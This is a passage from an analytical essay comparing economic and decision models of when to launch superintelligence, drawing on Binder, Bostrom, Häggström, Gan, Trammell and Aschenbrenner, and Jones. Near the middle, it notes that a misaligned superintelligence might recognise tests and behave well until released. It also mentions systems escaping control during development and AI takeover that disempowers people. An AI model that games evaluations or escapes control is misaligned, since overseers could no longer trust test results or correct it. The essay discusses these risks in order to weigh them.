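Suppose humanity launches superintelligence after *T* years. It must first survive the wait, with probability *S*(*T*), and then the launch, which ends in catastrophe with probability *p*(*T*). If a successful launch removes all further danger, the chance of reaching safety is

*S*(*T*)(1 − *p*(*T*)).

Let *λ* be the background risk per year, so that *S*(*T*) = *e*^(−*λT*). Let safety research reduce the transition risk at a steady proportional rate *σ*, so that *p*(*T*) = *p*₀*e*^(−*σT*), where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today. A short extra wait reduces the transition risk at a rate of *σp* a year. It also adds background risk at a rate of *λ* a year, but this only matters in the cases where the launch would have gone well, which have probability 1 − *p*. Waiting therefore improves the odds as long as *σp* is greater than *λ*(1 − *p*). The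 best moment to launch is when the two are equal, which gives

*p* = *λ*/(*λ* + *σ*).

If the transition risk is already below this threshold, humanity should launch at once. Otherwise it should wait (1/*σ*) ln(*p*₀/*p*) years.

Suppose the initial transition risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the threshold for launching is about 1 per cent and the wait is about 30 years. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, the threshold is about 9 per cent and the wait is 8 years. A higher background risk therefore strengthens the case for launching sooner. The table shows the chance of reaching safety in each case.

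| Background risk per year | Launch at once | Wait 8 years | Wait 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 1% | 80% | 84% | 73% |

Misjudging the background risk in either direction is harmful. Ord's estimates for all risks except AI correspond to a little under 0.1 per cent a year, which supports the longer wait. If the background risk were 0.0001 per cent a year, at the bottom of the range of estimates for existential catastrophe, the best wait would be about a century.

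The speed of safety research matters just as much. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent and research that reduces the transition risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 79 years. If research reduced that risk by less than 0.4 per cent a year, waiting would not be worthwhile. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

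Binder's model also implies that humanity should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous it is. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, a civilisation that never launches will certainly die out, and even a poor chance of safety is better than none. But this assumes that people cannot keep reducing the background risk in other ways, such as by disarming or preparing for pandemics.

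*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison, but guesses that launching today carries a 50 per cent risk and that each year of alignment research removes one percentage point. It concludes that delay reduces the total risk unless a year without superintelligence adds more than about 1 per cent of risk from other sources. On Binder's reasoning, this threshold should be 2 per cent, because half of the futures lost during the delay would have been lost in the launch anyway. Ord's estimate of background risk is far below both figures. The strongest case for haste would therefore be that a new technology, such as advanced synthetic biology, could soon let almost anyone cause a catastrophe.

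### Why frightened actors would launch too early

A government choosing a launch date may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it fears destruction in a nuclear war, it may face a yearly risk of 1 per cent even though the risk to humanity is only 0.1 per cent. It would then wait 8 years instead of 30 and launch at a transition risk of 9 per cent, which would lower humanity's chance of reaching safety from 96 to 90 per cent.

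Binder warned that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire by making superintelligence safe enough for a frightened government to launch but still too dangerous for humanity. Suppose the transition risk is 12 per cent and a new technique cuts it to 8 per cent. The government would launch at once, but without the technique the risk would have fallen to its threshold of 9 per cent in under three years anyway. Publication would do harm only if something else would have happened in those years, such as a treaty that persuaded the government to wait longer.

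Self-interest can also favour delay. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states that weigh the expected gains from racing against the possible harm from an unaligned superintelligence. Pausing becomes a state's best response once the danger passes a threshold, which depends on the gap in capability between the rivals. This is compatible with Binder's warning, because a government that expects to be destroyed soon has much less to lose by gambling than a secure one.

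### The surgery analogy and the 97 per cent figure

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette some critics invoke. A patient with advanced heart disease has a small risk of dying each day and could remove that risk through a dangerous operation. The patient has to consider how risky the operation is, how long a successful one would extend life, and whether a better surgeon might soon be available. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and Bostrom answers that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds it.

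He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, which here means that only the interests of existing people count. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

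(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

At the break-even risk of 97 per cent, a person would exchange 40 expected years for a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42. Bostrom told critics that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows such a risk to be acceptable, because the model leaves out considerations such as fairness and risk aversion. The figure also depends almost entirely on a cure for ageing. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

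Average life expectancy also does not show how gains and deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills. The calculation therefore gives the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Few people would accept the second option, and the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to have children. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a risky technology develop, and that it would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. Both are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they also mean that life expectancy alone cannot determine whether a launch is justified.

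### Safety progress, discounting and risk aversion

When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, his formula has almost the same form as Binder's, but the yearly danger is now ordinary death. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate, *λ*, of 2.5 per cent a year. If *σ* is 10 per cent, Binder's threshold is 20 per cent, so a launch with a 20 per cent risk should go ahead at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 8 months for this case, because Bostrom converts yearly progress slightly differently and allows for some deaths after the launch. When the aim was humanity's survival and the background risk was 0.1 per cent, the best wait was 30 years.

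The next table shows how the best wait changes when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
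| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launch is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and all years count equally, the best wait is 9.4 years when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. At 90 per cent a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years, because researchers soon finish most of the work. At 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once, because too many people would die before research made much difference.

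Discounting means giving less weight to benefits the later they come. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about as much as 33 years without discounting, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk for an immediate launch then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it rises to 72 per cent. Discounting can favour an earlier launch if the improvement is large enough, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

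Aversion to risk also favours waiting. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or double their remaining lifespan. Bostrom models this reluctance by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before. In his medium setting, based on health-economics research, a person would take that gamble if the chance of winning was above 60 per cent. This alone would lower the break-even risk only from 97 to 93 per cent. For someone who insisted on a 90 per cent chance of winning, the same kind of formula would put it at about 42 per cent.

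Bostrom's constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of a world population of 8.3 billion. His model uses 2.5 per cent, more than three times the actual rate, which is low because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. At the actual rate, his formula gives a best wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months for an initial risk of 20 per cent. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

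### Future generations

Even without that correction, the best launch date for existing people can be very bad for humanity's survival. The table applies both standards to the same launch. It assumes an initial transition risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, a background risk of 0.1 per cent, and Bostrom's death rates.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Humanity's chance of reaching safety | Life expectancy of people alive today |
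|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 1,120 years |
| 8 months | 19% | 81% | 1,120 years |
| 8 years | 9% | 90% | 1,050 years |
| 30 years | 1% | 96% | 680 years |

Waiting 8 years reduces existing people's life expectancy by about 6 per cent and halves the chance that humanity never reaches safety. Anyone who gave even modest weight to future generations would probably accept this. Waiting 30 years is a harder choice because, at the death rate Bostrom assumes, more than half of the people alive today would die before the launch.

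Many readers objected that Bostrom had excluded future generations. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He had also intended to analyse which timing minimises existential risk, but left that for possible future work. Such an analysis might reach a conclusion like the one he argued for in 2003, that if future generations count, reducing existential risk can justify even a very long delay in technological development.

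### Other preferences and consent

A calculation of lifespans leaves out other things that people want for themselves and others. One commenter mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world. He left the wish for the world not to end to his postponed analysis of existential risk.

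The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that concern for children and parents cancels out only among people who are already alive. He cares about later generations too, which the calculation leaves out. He also doubts that people want longer lives as much as Bostrom assumes. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. The guess doesn't come from a survey, but it is a reasonable challenge to a model that infers people's willingness to gamble from their expected years of life.

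Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom does not discuss consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, which he thinks would go too far. He proposes that the developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

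Bostrom told a commenter that the patient would presumably make the final decision, but an analysis of the options could still help them decide. An analysis of the options for AI could likewise help, regardless of who ought to decide. He added that the actual decision about AI would probably come from a process that is not fully legitimate, so the practical question is how different people might influence it. His reply defends the usefulness of his calculations, but it does not give anyone permission to act on them.

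A majority vote would not fully solve the problem either. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people tend to gain more from an early launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. A young majority might vote for a delay that some dying people oppose, or an older majority might vote for a risk that the young oppose. Children and future people could not vote. Delay also affects people without their consent, but it leaves them with existing dangers, whereas a launch deliberately creates a new one. Someone who thinks this difference matters morally can require consent for a launch without requiring it for every delay.

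Häggström also suspects Bostrom of wanting to have it both ways. Politicians may remember the surgery analogy as an argument for speed, while Bostrom can tell critics that he only explored one moral perspective. Bostrom states that his analysis does not imply any particular policy, but he also condenses it into advice to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before full deployment. People can easily repeat that advice without its assumptions.

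### Moving fast and then pausing

That advice comes from a model in which safety research becomes much more productive once researchers have an AGI to study. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before wide deployment. During the pause, researchers can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research.

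In Bostrom's main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25 per cent a year for the next 12 months. Together, these two periods reduce the risk by almost half. The rate then slows to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and to 2 per cent a year after that. If AGI is available immediately, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent or more.

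These lengths match the ends of the periods that Bostrom assumed, so the best pause is short largely because he assumed that the burst of safety progress would be short. A short pause can also leave a high risk. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause for existing people is again 1.3 years, after which the launch still has a 26 per cent chance of killing everyone.

If decision-makers can also speed up Phase 1, they should often do so. When AGI would normally take five years and an immediate launch carries a 20 per cent risk, the best plan in Bostrom's model is to develop AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. This would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years. The case for both the acceleration and the pause depends on research being much more effective after AGI exists than before.

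In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, so researchers test it each time they have reduced its risk by another 20 per cent. The chance that it fails a test equals its remaining risk. The best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. In one scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the average risk at launch. In another, it lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk.

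This assumes that test results reflect the real danger and that leaders act on them. A misaligned superintelligence might recognise a test and behave well until it is released. Häggström raises this possibility in response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had claimed that everyone in Washington would know if there were systems with the abilities of "a country of geniuses". If the most dangerous systems are the best at passing tests, repeated passes could make a launch look safer than it is.

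Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bostrom warns that AI may make the world more dangerous shortly before superintelligence arrives. He mentions biological weapons, drone swarms, disrupted politics and a major war, and treats these dangers as a reason to keep the pause short. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best pause in his first scenario would fall from 1.3 years to about 7 months if the death rate doubled when AGI became available.

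The same warning can also be a reason not to rush through Phase 1, since rushing would leave people less time to prepare. In Bostrom's model, the death rate changes when AGI arrives, and decision-makers cannot reduce that change by developing AI more slowly or restricting its dangerous uses.

### The case for deliberate delay

People who want to wait can delay superintelligence for a limited time, or until developers meet a safety standard, without giving it up permanently. Meanwhile, they can work on both transition risk and background risk. Medical progress without superintelligence would make such a delay much less harmful to existing people. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that would reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Most people could then wait 50 years for a safer launch, and fewer would die during those years than during ten years at present death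 rates. He does not estimate how likely such treatments are, so his main results cannot show whether it would be better to develop them first.

Gan models a delay during AI development instead of after it. A laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, research to make AI more capable and research to make it safer. A regulator caps the monthly risk of losing control of AI and sets a deadline that limits the delay, so that a rival does not overtake the laboratory. Each more capable system adds risk when the laboratory develops it and more risk every month it operates.

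Gan bases his numbers on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, going from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The regulator allows 12 months of delay. To keep below the ceiling, researchers must reduce the final system's monthly risk to about one fifty-seventh of what it would be without any safety research. This would take about 17 months even if the laboratory used all its computing power for safety research. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

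One of Gan's solutions is to do safety research first and follow the original development path later. Computing power doubles every six months in his scenario, so a laboratory that starts a year late can develop AI at the original speed with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even with the lowest productivity at which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

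This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to leave the pause until the end. Gan accepts that research may be more productive at that stage, but a late pause cannot undo a catastrophe that happens during development. Bostrom's models place all the danger from AI at the launch, apart from a possible rise in the death rate beforehand. Moving quickly towards AGI is much less attractive if unreleased systems can already escape control.

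Bostrom gives many reasons why a pause could make matters worse. Development might move to a less careful country or into secret military projects. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause or never allow development to resume. A pause that came too early could make people less willing to support a later one.

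The dangers of pausing depend on who does it. A leading company could use its lead for safety work without any new enforcement system, but Bostrom puts the present lead at only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his models favour. A government could impose a longer pause but might exempt its military. An international agreement could prevent rivals from catching up, but countries might cheat, and strict enforcement would increase the risk of a permanent ban or global tyranny. Bostrom thinks a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspections, might avoid some of these problems. His objections apply much more strongly to a permanent worldwide ban than to a temporary pause with published conditions for ending it.

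### If the launch does not make the world safe

Binder's model assumes that a successful launch reduces the background risk to zero. If a yearly risk *λ′* remains, the best threshold for surviving to any given later date is

*p* = (*λ* − *λ′*)/(*λ* − *λ′* + *σ*).

The best time to launch depends on how much superintelligence would reduce the background risk, because humanity faces the remaining risk either way. If superintelligence only halved a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the threshold would fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent and the best wait would rise from 30 years to 37. If it did not reduce that risk at all, the threshold would be zero.

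Bostrom's calculations include some deaths after the launch, but his main models assume that the low death rate lasts and that everyone receives the treatments. The models also count deaths as the only cost of misaligned AI. Because an AI takeover might leave some or all people alive, Bostrom says that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be above 97 per cent, plausibly as high as 100 per cent. Under his assumptions, permanent disempowerment could count as a success if people lived long enough.

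He gives life after a successful launch a positive value, usually at least as high as that of life today. Allowing for a tyranny worse than death would lower the break-even risk, but calculating by how much would require estimating how likely and how bad that tyranny would be.

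## Economic models of growth and survival

Economists have asked whether faster technological progress makes a civilisation more or less likely to survive, a broader question than Binder and Bostrom's about when to launch superintelligence. One group of models suggests that progress often gets a civilisation out of danger. Another suggests that even infinite wealth would rarely justify a substantial risk of extinction. The two groups differ mainly in their assumptions about how safe the world would be without AI.

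### Why speed can reduce risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology. Each level has its own dangers, such as engineered viruses, and its own protections, such as rapid vaccine production. The area under a graph of the hazard rate over time is the cumulative risk *X*, and the chance of survival is *e*^(−*X*). Faster progress shortens the time a civilisation spends at each level, which narrows the curve without raising it and so reduces the cumulative risk.

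Suppose a civilisation takes 100 years to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. The area under the risk curve is 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If the stage takes 50 years instead, the area is 0.1 and the chance is 90 per cent. Passing through the stage faster improves the chance of survival even if progress brings more dangerous technology sooner. People at the time would see the yearly risk rise and might blame the acceleration, but without it they would have faced the same dangers later and for longer.

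A temporary acceleration can improve the odds of long-run survival only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, with or without the acceleration. Stopping growth is the worst choice in this model, because it leaves the hazard rate at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

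The argument also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. In the paper's counterexample, technology makes the world more dangerous while safeguards improve on a fixed timetable, dividing the hazard by the square of the time elapsed. The total risk is finite if technology grows with the square root of time, but infinite if it grows with time to the power of 1.5, in which case nobody survives in the long run. A takeoff could resemble this counterexample more than the main model, since AI would speed up AI research far more than treaties, courts or elections.

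### How wealth could pay for safety

This first model does not explain why the hazard rate should ever fall. Aschenbrenner (2020) had proposed a reason in *Existential risk and growth*, building on a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that inventors in Jones's model choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while the lives they could lose become more valuable, so they give up more consumption for safety.

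Environmental economists use the Kuznets curve to describe how pollution rises as a country industrialises, then falls once its citizens are rich enough to pay for clean air. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk follows the same inverted U, and faster growth raises risk at first but makes it start falling sooner. His popular essay *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, says more bluntly that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety.

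The 2024 version has a simpler economy. Society can produce an amount *A*, consumes a share *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

*δ* = *δ̄A*^*α* *x*^*β*,

where *δ̄* is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard and a smaller *x* lowers it. The model assumes that *β* is greater than *α*, which means that a society could reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all its new output on safety. If it could not, only economic ruin would prevent an eventual catastrophe.

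A planner chooses *x* by weighing consumption against survival. The result depends on *γ*, often called risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At *γ* = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and utility never rises above a fixed ceiling. Long-term survival is possible in the model only if *γ* is above 1, because extra consumption then becomes almost worthless compared with staying alive, and the planner keeps giving up consumption for safety. At 1 or below, extra consumption stays valuable enough that the hazard either falls too slowly for the area under its curve to be finite or settles at a constant rate.

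Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran one simulation with *γ* = 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year and a current hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years to just under 0.2 per cent, then declines. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

In this simulation, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve. Less than a tenth of the remaining risk comes before the hazard peaks. The time of perils therefore lasts for centuries, and most of its danger comes after societies have started to pay for safety.

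### Whether governments would buy safety

The planner in these models acts for the whole world. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft in 2019, Carl Shulman objected that rivalry matters more than wealth. If countries could cooperate and understood the risks, they could already combine high consumption with very low existential risk. If they cannot cooperate, a country that fears conquest will pay for dangerous weapons no matter how rich it is. The Cold War supports his argument, since nuclear arsenals grew for decades while the economies of the countries building them also grew.

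Another participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why many of the draft's graphs spanned hundreds of years, when discussions of AI risk usually cover the next 20 to 100. This mismatch is a serious problem for applying the curve to a takeoff, because rising incomes take generations to change what voters and governments will pay for, and superintelligence might arrive sooner.

*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a detailed critique of the 2020 version, found that other, equally reasonable assumptions could easily overturn its conclusions. The reviewers still accepted that people care more about preserving their future as they become better off, so a richer society should spend more on safety. A companion piece, *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, considered whether danger comes from knowing how to make something or from making it. A design for a nuclear weapon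 harms nobody until someone builds the weapon. If the same is true of AI, governments could intervene between invention and use, although copying software takes far less effort than enriching uranium.

One of the two mechanisms in the 2024 version, spending less time at each dangerous level, works without a planner, provided the hazard eventually falls. The other, the curve of risk against wealth, depends on somebody competent choosing safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefits of acceleration, and they cite work in which Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal. They also say that their paper is not a case against regulating dangerous technology, since growth helps in their model largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

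### When speed itself is dangerous

In the models so far, the hazard depends on the level of technology, whereas transition risk comes from the advances themselves. If each advance is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, as in the "Russian roulette" version of Jones's 2016 model, running the experiments sooner brings any disaster forward but doesn't change the total risk. Faster progress raises the total risk if running many experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, and lowers it if doing so makes each one safer.

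Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard grows with the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. Without any policy, acceleration lowers the total risk if *ζ* is below 1 and raises it if *ζ* is above 1. Once a planner is paying for safety, that threshold rises to 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), which is 3 if *β* and *γ* are both 2. Faster progress leads the planner to spend more on safety, and the same spending can protect against several experiments at once. Such shared protection is realistic for only some precautions. Testing sewage for new diseases helps against accidents at every laboratory, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

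A simple illustration combines state risk with transition risk. Let *δ* now be a constant yearly hazard from existing technology, let *g* be the growth rate, and let speed add a hazard of *κg*². Technology takes 1/*g* years to grow by a factor of about 2.7, so the total risk over that stretch of progress is

(*δ* + *κg*²)/*g* = *δ*/*g* + *κg*.

As growth speeds up, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, at *g* = √(*δ*/*κ*). The table shows the chance of catastrophe over the stretch for invented values of *κ*, with *δ* set at 0.1 per cent a year.

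| Growth per year | *κ* = 2.5 (safest speed 2%) | *κ* = 0.1 (safest speed 10%) | *κ* = 0.001 (safest speed 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 53% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 92% | 9.6% | 0.2% |

At 2 per cent growth, the last two columns are almost the same, although their safest growth rates differ by a factor of ten. A long period of ordinary growth would therefore be weak evidence of how dangerous much faster growth would be.

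Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress brings more consumption and less risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the safest rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, as it does in the illustration. 2PM nevertheless concludes that risk "is outrun" and advises executives to speed up. That does not follow, because the safest rate may be positive but still lower than the present one.

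In Gan's model, slowing an AI takeoff prolongs the danger from operating AI systems without reducing the danger that comes with each gain in capability. Without safety research, the fastest takeoff would therefore be the safest. Delay helps only because researchers can use the time to make later systems safer, so whether a takeoff would be faster than the safest speed depends on what they could do with that time.

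A takeoff lasting months probably exceeds the safest speed, because the protections in these models, such as safety research and the shift in public spending that is supposed to follow rising wealth, take time to work. Present economic growth could easily be below the safest speed, so one can consistently favour faster progress in medicine and disease detection and slower progress in frontier AI. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post that criticises treating stagnation as safe, also leaves open whether to accelerate, favour protective technologies or "shut it all down".

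### A gamble on faster growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal publication 2024) examines how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for growth. In its simple model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Both figures are illustrative. People can stop using AI at any time and keep what they have gained.

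Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings exceeds the yearly existential risk multiplied by this ratio. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, people should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

With logarithmic utility, that point is far away. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of 2.7. It is now six, and by the time it reaches ten, people are about 55 times richer. This takes 40 years, and the chance that AI has killed everyone by then is one in three. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, people should stop when a year of life is worth five years of consumption. Since it is already worth more than that, they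 should never start.

If *γ* is 2, the value of life rises much faster and reaches ten after consumption has grown by 57 per cent. People should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If *γ* is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2 per cent.

Jones points out that poorer people would accept more risk, because they gain more from extra consumption. When *γ* is 2 and the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the average American should not use AI at all. By the same formula, someone with half the average consumption should accept more than five years of AI use, with a total risk of about 10 per cent.

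### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys faster growth from then on. He includes an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite, which is a more abrupt singularity than hyperbolic growth would bring.

When *γ* is 2, the utility of consuming *c* times today's American average is 7 − 1/*c*, and the utility of being dead is 0. Life today is therefore worth 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Someone whose consumption would otherwise never grow should accept a risk of death of at most one in seven, or 14 per cent, for infinite wealth. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, which would provide half the gain anyway. The highest acceptable risk is therefore about 7 per cent.

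The table gives Jones's cut-offs, the highest one-off risks of extinction worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
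| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If *γ* is 1 or lower, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

Longer lives raise the highest extinction risk worth accepting because their benefit does not level off as the benefit of consumption does. Halving the death rate increases expected years of life, after discounting, from 50 to about 67, which would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction even if AI brought no growth. Bostrom's figure of 97 per cent comes from the same effect with a much larger gain in lifespan. Both results depend on AI being the only way to lengthen lives, and Jones assumes that death rates would never improve without it.

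Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cut-off for acceptable extinction risk. When Jones reduces the discount rate, the cut-off for infinite consumption at *γ* = 2 falls from 7 to 3 per cent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 per cent. This increase comes largely from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster, and the calculation counts all the additional people. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent.

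### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones took the development of AI as given and asked what people should pay to make it safer. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person.

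Jones's main case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade. It also assumes that spending could cut this risk by at most half, and that spending equal to one year's output would cut it by a quarter. Jones calculates that Americans should spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years to reduce the risk, even if they care only about themselves. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent. It was worth spending at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and nothing in 33 per cent, mostly those in which the risk was small or hard to reduce.

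These percentages seem too high given Jones's figures. In the main case, spending cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but ten years of spending would cost about $134,000. His equation appears to compare the value of a whole remaining life with one year of lost consumption instead of ten. If all ten years count, the main case justifies no spending, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4 per cent.

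The simulations use the same equation, so they probably also overstate how much should be spent. Jones's general argument still holds for anyone who thinks the risk is several per cent or who gives weight to future generations. Even a small fraction of his figures would far exceed actual spending. Ord estimated that around 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, while 1 per cent of American output is almost $300 billion.

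### The world without AI

In Jones's model, people without AI become 2 per cent richer every year and face no risk of extinction. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a world without technological progress remains exposed to its present dangers until one of them destroys it. In the 2025 version of their paper, they criticise earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

The table gives the cut-offs from Jones's formula after adding a background risk that AI would remove completely. They are for infinite consumption at *γ* = 2, with no change in ordinary death rates.

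| Background risk per year | Jones's main discount rate | His lower discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 18% |
| 1% | 39% | 67% |

Without background risk, people who care more about the future should be more cautious. Even a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, slightly more than Ord's figures imply for everything except AI, reverses this, because they also have more to lose if that risk continues. If AI left the background risk in place, the cut-off at the main discount rate would be about 7 per cent again. So the case for the gamble depends on AI making the world safer as well as richer.

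The formula compares using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better while research can still reduce the risk. A world that paused AI would also differ from both models, because people would still face other dangers but could keep reducing them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting protective technologies and discouraging dangerous ones may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

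## How AI could cause human extinction

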